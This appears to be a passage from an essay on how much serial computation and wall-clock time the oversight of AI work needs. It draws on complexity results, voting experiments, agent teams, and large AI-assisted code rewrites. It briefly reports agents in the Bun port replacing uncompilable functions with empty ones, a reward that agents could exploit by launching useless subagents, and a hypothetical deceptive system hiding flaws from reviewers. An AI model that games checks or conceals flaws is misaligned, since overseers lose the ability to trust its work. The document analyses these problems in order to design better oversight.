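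Chain of thought adds depth because the model runs a complete pass to choose each token and then reads that token in the next pass, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning form a chain of 1,000 passes. Svete and Sabharwal (2025) explain in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* that chains of polynomial length let a transformer solve exactly the problems in P. If the chain grows only logarithmically with input length, the model is still limited to problems in TC⁰.

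These theorems describe what the best possible network can compute as inputs grow without limit. Training may not find that network. On an input of fixed size, a model with 100 layers may handle a chain of 20 steps in a single pass.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues hypothesize that progress on many important machine learning problems requires more serial computation, and that more parallel computation is not enough. They call a problem parallel if circuits with majority gates can solve it at polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth, and inherently serial otherwise. A tree of ordinary gates can compute a majority in logarithmic depth, so their definition matches the one based on NC and rests on the same unproved assumption.

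Liu and colleagues propose four families of inherently serial problems: cellular automata, the motion of many interacting bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical questions. The case for moving bodies is strong because colliding billiard balls can carry out any computation, so predicting where they end up is as hard as running a program. Liu and colleagues apply this to video. A model that records every object's position can work out the next frame in one step. If it loses track of an object that has moved out of view, it has to replay everything since the object was last visible.

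Their case for mathematical questions is weaker. In a school word problem, each quantity depends on earlier ones, which resembles the P-complete problem of evaluating an arithmetic circuit, but the resemblance alone does not prove that word problems are P-complete. School problems usually need only a few operations and rarely involve multiplying many quantities together, so their circuits usually have low degree, and the flattening theorem of Valiant and colleagues applies to such circuits. Liu and colleagues also suggest a rule of thumb that a problem is probably serial if the obvious way to compute it is a long chain of simple steps. That rule wrongly classifies Rule 90 and carrying digits in addition as serial.

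They also prove a theorem about diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps and so look sequential. If one pass of the underlying network stays within TC⁰, the whole process does too, even with unlimited steps. Every step refines the same answer of fixed size, and the process converges so quickly that a constant number of steps is accurate enough. In one experiment they cite, a diffusion model for text did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. The theorem doesn't cover answers whose complexity grows with the problem, poorly trained networks, or networks trained on a different objective.

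### Filling in text in parallel, or reasoning without text

Masked diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill in several at each step. Svete and Sabharwal prove that an idealised model of this kind, with polynomially many blanks and polylogarithmically many steps, can solve the problems in NC and no others. For example, it can evaluate a small arithmetic expression in three steps by working out separate brackets at the same time, while a chain of thought takes eleven. It can check a log of length n for unapproved deletions in about log n steps.

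This does not contradict the theorem of Liu and colleagues, because the two results concern different models. Svete and Sabharwal prove a similar limit for models that fill in blanks in random order and predict each one perfectly. Such a model must sometimes fill in the final answer first, so a single pass must be enough to compute it. Their more powerful model chooses the easy blanks first, can rewrite them later, and has room for intermediate results. It is an open question whether training can teach a network to choose blanks this well.

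They conclude that, if P differs from NC, masked diffusion has no benefit on P-complete problems such as evaluating circuits, linear programming and applying if-then rules. This is true by the standard of NC, but a model that fills in one level at a time could still evaluate a circuit with 1,000 levels of 1,000 gates each in about 1,000 steps, while a chain of thought that writes one gate at a time needs a million.

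Xu and Sato (2026) prove a general version of this comparison in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*. In latent reasoning, a model passes its internal activations back through its layers instead of writing words. It needs a number of loops proportional to the depth of the computation, whereas chain of thought needs a number of written steps proportional to the total work. Latent reasoning therefore takes less time but needs a larger network, because the network must grow with the work.

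They trained small transformers of both kinds on four tasks and measured accuracy:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 shuffles | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Deciding whether two points in a network connect | 95.8% | 99.0% | 81.4% | 100% |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% | 99.7% | 47.6% | 82.5% |
| Counting the edits between two strings | 72.9% | 90.7% | 80.9% | 94.8% |

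All four tasks have fast parallel methods, so the experiment shows how much time written reasoning can waste on such problems. It does not show that latent reasoning would help with a P-complete problem with large depth. Written reasoning did better than latent reasoning at estimating how many solutions a problem has, because a model can make random choices as it writes. It also produces text that reviewers can divide up and check, unlike a loop of internal activations.

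### One long chain or many short ones

The usual way to run extra computation in parallel is to have a model answer the same question many times and take the most common answer. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman et al., 2025) shows that this can be a very poor substitute for a longer chain of thought.

In one task, a model receives a jumbled list of links that form two separate paths, and must say which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a given starting point. If each path has 100 links, a solver that looks up one point's neighbours at a time can always succeed with 99 look-ups, but is right exactly half the time with 49 or fewer. In tests on open reasoning models, voting was also ineffective below a minimum length of reasoning.

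In another task, two paths connect each junction on the route to the next, one twice as long as the other. A chain of thought with only enough room for the shortest route has to choose the shorter path every time. With 20 pairs of paths, the chance of that is at most one in a million. With three times as much room, a simple method succeeds at least 92% of the time. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested small transformers trained for this task and a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. For both, over some range of lengths, slightly shorter chains needed many more votes to reach the same accuracy.

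But both tasks are reachability problems, so workers who shared a table of connections could solve them in a few rounds of doubling. The short chains do badly because they never exchange what they find. The results are therefore evidence against repeating a whole task independently, not against splitting it into parts.

Sharma and Chopra (2025) compared the two approaches on harder questions in *The Sequential Edge*. Five open models answered problems from the AIME mathematics competition and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. In the parallel version, a model made three, six or nine separate attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each, and the final answer was chosen by vote. In the sequential version, the model had the same total token budget but could read and improve on its earlier attempts. The sequential version did better in 43 of 45 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in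 one.

The size of the advantage varied a great deal. These are the average differences in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies:

| Models | AIME | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen3 models | 32 | 8 |
| The other three models | 9 | 2 |

The token limit may explain much of the Qwen3 result. If a model needs 6,000 tokens to finish a problem, none of its parallel attempts will finish, however many it makes, while the sequential version can continue. The larger Qwen3 model's parallel score on the 2024 problems was 43% with three attempts and 40% with nine, which fits this explanation. Differences of three or seven points on AIME also mean little, because they amount to only one or two problems out of 30.

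Voting also did poorly in an experiment on carrying out long procedures in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). At each turn, a Gemma 3 model either reasoned in writing or gave many immediate answers and voted, with about the same total number of tokens either way. Voting was only slightly better than a single immediate answer and far worse than written reasoning. The paper contrasts this with earlier results on mathematics and common-sense questions, where voting was highly competitive.

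Other experiments favour parallel reasoning. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, with a budget of 16,000 tokens, several separate chains gave about 22% higher accuracy than a single chain that the researchers extended past the point where the model would have stopped, by repeatedly telling it to wait and think more. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that starts several chains, stops when the first few finish, and takes a vote among those. This method was more accurate than ordinary voting and used less computation.

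The two sets of results are compatible. Repeating a chain of reasoning that is too short to reach an answer helps little, but once chains are long enough to finish, separate attempts can reveal mistakes that further reasoning would leave in place or make worse. It makes sense for an overseer using language models to let each reviewer reason long enough to finish before adding more reviewers.

### Teams of agents

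Teams of agents can divide a task as well as repeat it. An agent here is a language model that takes actions, such as searching the web or running code, and responds to the results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested such teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: one with no communication between agents, one with a coordinator, one in which the agents debated, and one that combined a coordinator with direct messages between agents. Every arrangement had about the same total token budget.

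| Benchmark | Success rate of a single agent | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

(The changes are relative, so +81% means that the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.)

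The financial questions divided well among agents. One agent could read regulatory news while others studied company filings and the effects on operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to search these sources one after another, and its research lacked breadth.

Kim and colleagues attribute the losses in Minecraft to strict sequential dependence, but their own example suggests that the team of agents lost because it spent a fixed budget on coordination. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks onto the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A sequence that short should not hinder a team. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two jobs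 only produced messages.

The same study also measured errors from missing context, in which an agent failed to use something already established. The rate of these errors was 24.1% in teams without communication, similar to the rate for single agents. Adding a coordinator reduced it to 8.3% but introduced misunderstandings and conflicts between agents at a rate of 1.8%. In teams that had a coordinator and also exchanged direct messages, the rate of misunderstandings and conflicts was 12.4%.

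An experimenter can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If depth is the obstacle, as in the task with two paths, longer chains help but more short ones don't. If workers lack context, giving them the missing facts helps without extra rounds, as it did when OpenAI's book-summarising model was given the question at every node. If coordination overhead is the problem, one agent with the same information and budget will do better, as in Minecraft.

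The fixed budget also puts teams at a disadvantage. With four agents, each can do a quarter as much reasoning, and the average budget was only 4,800 tokens per trial. A single agent took 7.2 reasoning turns and a team with a coordinator took 27.7 in total, but these figures measure the amount of work and don't show which finished sooner.

Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents help less when a single agent already does well, and start to hurt when the single agent's success rate passes about 45%. Of their findings, this one held up best in their statistical checks. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones they tested (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5), so the benchmarks on which a team is worthwhile have probably changed.

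### A million steps in a row

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) went to the opposite extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* and gave each agent a single step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

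Each agent was a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. It received the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the current positions and the previous move. It returned one move and the new positions, which went to the next agent. The system discarded answers in the wrong format. It also discarded answers longer than 750 tokens, because long answers were often a sign of confusion. For each step, it collected votes until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.

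The lead of three matters a great deal. If an agent has probability p of being right, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chance of completing s steps with a required lead of k is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

If an agent makes one mistake per 1,000 steps, the chain would contain about 1,000 mistakes without voting. With a required lead of two votes, the chance of a run with no mistakes is about 35%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. In the actual run, the system made no mistakes, although one step needed 18 votes.

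This removes one objection to tall trees and long relays, which is that errors must accumulate until the result is worthless. Voting works when mistakes are mostly independent. In an early test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. But if reviewers tend to make the same mistake, more votes make them more confident in the same wrong answer.

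The votes on one step can run in parallel, but the next step depends on their result, so elapsed time still grows in proportion to the number of steps. At one second per step, a million steps would take about 12 days.

The steps had to be done in order because of the strategy in the prompt, not because the puzzle is inherently sequential. The position of every disk after any number of moves follows directly from the binary digits of that number, so a million workers could each calculate their own starting position and begin at once. Knowing the correct positions in advance also allowed Meyerson and colleagues to test random steps in batches.

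The task was also easy to relay for other reasons. The positions of 20 disks fit into 32 bits, whereas volunteers in Ought's programming relay sometimes inherited ten pages of notes. The agents also never had to decide what to do next. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and they tested only whether agents could carry one out. In a preliminary experiment, agents did vote on how to split multiplications of five- and six-digit numbers, and with enough votes they solved at least 95% of them. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems cannot be split into such small steps.

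### Agents trained to work at the same time

In 2026, developers began to train models to divide work themselves. *W&D* (2026) describes how Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, learned to split tasks into subtasks for a swarm of agents working in parallel. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) sets out the reward from Moonshot's published account:

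reward = result + λ₁ × speedup + λ₂ × subagents finished

Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero. Early in training, the extra terms encouraged the main agent to try parallel work. If they had remained, the agent could have earned reward by launching other agents that did nothing useful. Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

The number of agents running at once is a poor measure of time saved. *SwarmBench* (2026) reports both the average number of subagents running at once and the speedup, which is the time the work would take in sequence divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but its speedup was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Redundant work and unnecessary waiting can cancel the benefit of more agents.

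*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which trains a team of agents for online research, also measures the longest dependent path. It counts the steps of the main agent and, for each batch of parallel subagents, the steps of the slowest one. Suppose the main agent takes 10 steps and sends out four subagents that take 5, 8, 12 and 20 steps. The total work is 55 steps and the longest path is 30, so the ideal speedup is 55/30, or about 1.8. Adding four more subagents that duplicate the slowest one raises the total work to 135 steps and the ideal speedup to 4.5, but the answer arrives no sooner. The paper therefore reports speedup together with the longest path, the total tokens and the quality of the answers.

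In software development tests, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that. This result measures token use rather than time, so it does not imply that a ninth agent would delay the work.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, on building whole software projects. Parallel subagents scored slightly higher than a single agent but cost several times as much. A single agent could recover some of the gain by checking its own work or restarting with a fresh context, so part of the gain had little to do with parallelism. When both had up to 20 hours of agent time on three hard tasks, the parallel subagents overtook the single agent late in the run at equal cost, unless the subagents' code broke.

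A fresh context frees an agent from the assumptions and mistakes it has accumulated over hours of work, although separation usually looks like a drawback in discussions of factored cognition. Little and colleagues' crowd workers had a similar problem with inherited mistakes when an early misreading of blurred text spread down the chain.

### From benchmarks to oversight

Benchmarks can show whether a particular model gains from a particular way of dividing a task. This helps people design reviews, because a pilot with models is much cheaper than one with people and can quickly reveal that a split loses essential context. However, benchmark results can't establish that a problem is inherently sequential, since a long chain may do better because the model failed to find a shallow method, because the short chains reached their length limit, or because voting discarded useful partial results.

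The tests also differ from oversight in that Kim and colleagues, like Sharma and Chopra, kept the total number of tokens the same. An overseer who has to approve an action by noon has limited time but may be able to use far more tokens. A team that finishes in half the time could then be the better choice, even if it uses ten times as many tokens.

In nearly all of these experiments, models produce answers that are graded by a program or against an answer key. Overseers, however, often only need to check an answer, and a trace lets them do that in parallel even if finding the answer took a long chain of steps. The experiments also don't include an adversary. The links in Mirtaheri and colleagues' puzzles were in random order, while a deceptive system could arrange its work so that a flaw is visible only to someone who reads several distant parts together.

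A more relevant experiment would plant flaws in the records of long AI projects. Some would be visible on one page, some only by comparing two pages, and some only after following a chain of 20 references. With the same deadline, one group of model reviewers would read everything in order and another would divide the pages. If the second group missed the flaws spread over two pages but found them after receiving a short summary of the other pages, the cause would be missing context. If, even with the summary, it missed the flaws that required following a chain of references, and found them only when the deadline allowed more rounds, the cause would be too few sequential steps.

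## How much wall-clock time overseers need

Depth counts steps, but an overseer with a deadline needs an answer in hours. Converting one into the other takes two figures for every task: how long someone works on it, and how long it waits before anyone starts. A review can't finish before its slowest chain of dependent tasks does, so

wall-clock time ≥ the sum of (working time + waiting time) along the slowest chain

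A chain with fewer tasks can take longer than one with more. For example, a chain of three tasks that each wait overnight for a reviewer takes longer than a chain of 1,000 tasks that software finishes in ten seconds each.

### Twenty rounds at three speeds

Bisecting a dispute over about a million steps takes 20 rounds. Suppose someone has to decide in each round which half to pursue, and that a person needs 15 minutes for this and a model ten seconds:

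| Who decides | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A person in every round | 20 × 15 minutes | 5 hours |
| A model in every round | 20 × 10 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Models in 19 rounds, a person in the last | 19 × 10 seconds + 15 minutes | about 18 minutes |

In the mixed arrangement, the person takes 15 of the 18 minutes, so making the models ten times as fast would save less than three minutes.

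These totals leave out waiting. If the person takes an average of two hours to start each new round, the total rises from five hours to 45. The mixed arrangement has only one such wait, so it takes about two hours and 20 minutes. Volunteers in one of Ought's trials completed about three assignments a day, and at that pace 20 rounds would take about a week.

In the mixed arrangement, if a model picks the wrong half in an early round, the person at the end sees a correct step and approves a false claim. With an independent 1% chance of error in each of the 19 rounds, this happens about 17% of the time. Checking the last step more carefully would not reveal the error.

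At 15 minutes each, 1,000 unrelated files would take one reviewer 250 hours and 100 reviewers 2.5 hours, while the all-human dispute takes five hours whether there is one reviewer or 100. More people can still shorten a dispute indirectly by reducing the time it waits for someone to be free. One person handling ten disputes in rotation needs 50 hours to finish them, while ten or more people need five.

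### How developers checked very large rewrites

In 2026, AI agents rewrote several large programs much faster than anyone could read the results. One was Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, which its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how up to about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. (Anthropic owns Bun.)

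Much of the checking ran in parallel. For each of the 1,448 files, one copy of Claude wrote the new version and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewing copies saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning. Bun's automated tests, about 60,000 of them with more than a million individual checks, also ran in up to 60 groups at once.

The stages themselves had to come in order. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* supplies the times for the two middle stages:

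| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Discuss how to translate each pattern, and write a guide | about 3 hours of discussion |
| Try the guide on three files | not reported |
| Translate all the files | about 2 days |
| Fix about 16,000 compiler errors | about 12 hours |
| Make the program run, pass every test and clean up | about a week |

The guide came first because agents would have copied any mistake in it into 1,448 files. Even after the trial, problems appeared that only a person watching the whole run noticed. Two minutes into the full translation, agents working in the same folder began undoing each other's changes, and Sumner had to revise their instructions before they could continue. Later, when functions wouldn't compile, some agents replaced them with empty ones.

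Fixing the compiler errors also involved steps that had to happen in order. According to *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's history, the agents checked 96 components one by one, in tiers. A component can compile only after the components it uses, so the wait depends more on the number of tiers than on the number of components.

The last stage was a loop of testing and repair. In the two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Clearing the last 23 on Linux took another day and a half. This slowdown is consistent with the agents fixing most failures in parallel while a few needed many consecutive repairs, though the last bugs may simply have been harder. Some delays were unrelated to the work. Sumner had forgotten to raise a disk setting, so one slow search could freeze the machine for minutes.

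Sumner read much of the new code next to the old, and otherwise checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies. The final change added just over a million lines. If a person can read 500 lines an hour, reading it all would take about 2,000 hours, but 50 people could split the work and finish in a 40-hour week. The obstacle to a full human reading was therefore the total labor required, rather than a long series of steps that had to happen in sequence.

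The 11 days also end when Sumner merged the new code into the main version, before its release. Afterwards the team went through 11 rounds of security review, began testing the parsers around the clock with generated inputs, and fixed 19 known regressions. In one of these, the agents had put in a temporary value that a later stage was meant to replace but didn't, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began shipping with the Rust version 34 days after the merge. Bun's own release was still in preview after 55 days, five times as long as the port had taken, although the team was also making other improvements.

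When GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agents, it instead replaced one component per pull request (a proposed change that others can review before it enters the main version) and shipped 135 releases along the way (Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026). The rebuild took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026). The lead engineer, Stephen Toub, said it took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of his own time. Teammates reviewed the work, but no person read all 800,000 lines (Jovanović, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, 2026).

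GitHub's port took about nine times as long as Bun's, for a program of roughly similar size, but it wasn't necessarily nine times as deep. GitHub was replacing parts of a product that people were using and that colleagues were still changing, whereas Sumner replaced everything at once on a separate copy. Toub's three weeks were only about a fifth of the elapsed time, and the published figures don't show how much of the rest was testing, reviewing or waiting.

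Checking software can take far longer than writing it when tests don't cover what users depend on. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes a rewrite of the service that connects customers' software to Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the new service's core in about a week. Because users rely on quirks that no test covers, the team checked the new service against the old one, and agents traced and fixed the differences. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that this took months. More computers can compare more requests per hour, but a situation that arises only at the end of a quarter won't come up in a week of traffic.

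At the other extreme, InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026) describes a highly parallel job in which Uber's agents removed more than 16,000 obsolete feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off). After an independent automated check, each removal went to the team that owned the code for review. Teams can do hundreds of these reviews at once because they rarely need to know what another team decided about a different flag.

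### What measured review times show

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell AI tools or use them heavily. Academic studies cover many more projects, but they usually rely on a cruder measure, how long a pull request stays open.

Estimates of how quickly pull requests are closed or merged differ widely. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that pull requests by OpenAI's Codex closed about ten times faster than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every quarter, but that the overall difference was negligible. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people with little or no ownership of the code wrote pull requests with AI help, those that were merged took less than a day on average.

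A short time may only mean that nobody reviewed the work. *On Autopilot?* also found that most of the AI-assisted pull requests were closed without explicit review, possibly because they dealt with easy tasks. Studies disagree about how common this is. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the share for pull requests written by people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of agents' pull requests had some recorded review, but only other agents had reviewed 58% of those, so people left a recorded review on about 30% of all the agents' pull requests.

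The samples and definitions differ. The developer who started the agent often reads its code, and researchers can count this person as a reviewer or as an author checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone determines whether agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's or less. Some people also read code without leaving a comment.

The number of review rounds approximates depth better than elapsed time does, because each round has to wait for the one before. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people. If a review normally has five rounds a day apart, the extra rounds add about half a day. The number of rounds can still be higher than the depth, because a reviewer who raises three unrelated objections on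 three different days creates three rounds where one would have been enough.

These measurements cannot establish how much time a review *needs*, because a pull request that stays open for three days may have received only 20 minutes of attention. According to a summary on daily.dev, Microsoft's .NET team found after ten months and 878 agent-written pull requests that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it. The cause could be a shortage of reviewers, which hiring would fix, or that each judgement depends on earlier ones, in which case hiring would not help. Elapsed time also depends on an organisation's habits. Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* argues that agents can finish such projects in months but that change management, the organisation's process for approving and adopting changes, still sets the pace.

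A trial could separate some of these causes by assigning extra reviewers to a random half of the projects. Any time saved would have come from queues or from work that people could share. To learn whether the remaining time reflects sequential depth or habit, researchers would need to record when each reviewer started and stopped, and which earlier findings they used.

### Ways to save time, and their costs

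Using models in place of people reduces both the time spent on oversight and the time spent waiting for it. Microsoft's *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026) describes a day on which nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests, or about 135 each. Even if the engineers did nothing else for an eight-hour day, they would have had under four minutes per pull request. Automated checks and AI reviewers examined every change, while the engineers focused on riskier changes and on cases where the checks or reviewers disagreed.

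Disagreement between reviewers helps reveal errors only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Most of Bun's known regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Rust removes a certain kind of check from release versions, along with any work done inside the check, and Zig doesn't. The AI reviewers and the tests missed these cases. People might have missed them too, but two copies of the same model are especially likely to miss the same errors. They then wouldn't disagree, so no person would be called in.

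Overseers can also let the work continue while they check it. Suppose a project has ten stages, each needing a day of work and a day of checking. The project takes 20 days if the team waits for each stage to pass before starting the next, and 11 if it starts the next stage immediately. A failed check adds two days to either schedule. A team that waited has to redo the stage and check it again, while a team that continued has to redo both the stage and the day's work built on it. In this example, continuing is always nine days faster, provided that the team can completely undo a faulty stage. The drawbacks are that some work is wasted and that unchecked results are in use for a time.

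A third option is to require work in parts that reviewers can check separately, as GitHub did with its components. This burdens whoever does the work. Sumner decided against porting Bun piece by piece partly because the old and new halves would have needed temporary code to connect them. Reviewers may also miss flaws that involve several parts. Better explanations might help them. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded to and finished well-structured pull requests sooner, although those may also have contained simpler changes.

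Finally, overseers can slow the system down. If agents submit 60 changes an hour and ten reviewers spend 15 minutes on each, the reviewers finish 40 an hour and the backlog grows by 20. After eight hours, 160 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait four hours before anybody opens it. Limiting the agents to slightly fewer than 40 an hour keeps the queue short without rushing the reviewers. But it doesn't change the depth of a single review, and it cuts the agents' output by a third, which an organisation with faster competitors may be reluctant to accept.

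### Actions that cannot be undone

Late checking is safe only when

time to check + time to undo < time until the harm becomes permanent

A reviewer who discovers within a week that an agent deleted the wrong files can restore them if the company keeps backups for 30 days. But if the agent published a password, someone may have copied it within seconds, and deleting the page won't help. Work can also become harder to undo as it spreads. Sumner could withdraw merged code before a release, but once users run it, a bug may already have damaged their data.

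It makes sense to save slow human review for irreversible actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and only ten are irreversible. Reviewing those ten for 15 minutes each takes a person two and a half hours, while reviewing all 1,000 would take 250 hours. The other 990 can go ahead while models check them.

This depends on recognising the ten in advance. An irreversible action mistaken for a reversible one goes through before anyone has checked it. Sorting actions one at a time can also fail. Copying a password into a private log is easy to undo, and publishing a log is harmless if it contains nothing secret, but doing both leaks the password. Overseers therefore have to check the agent's earlier actions before approving the publication.

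Waiting can also cause permanent harm. If an intruder is copying a hospital's records, a defensive agent that needs five hours of human deliberation before disconnecting a server will act too late. Overseers can agree beforehand on a few responses that the agent may use immediately, such as disconnecting a machine that staff can reconnect later. The deliberation still takes five hours, but it happens before the emergency. In an emergency that nobody anticipated, overseers must choose between acting on a partial review and accepting the damage done while they finish it.
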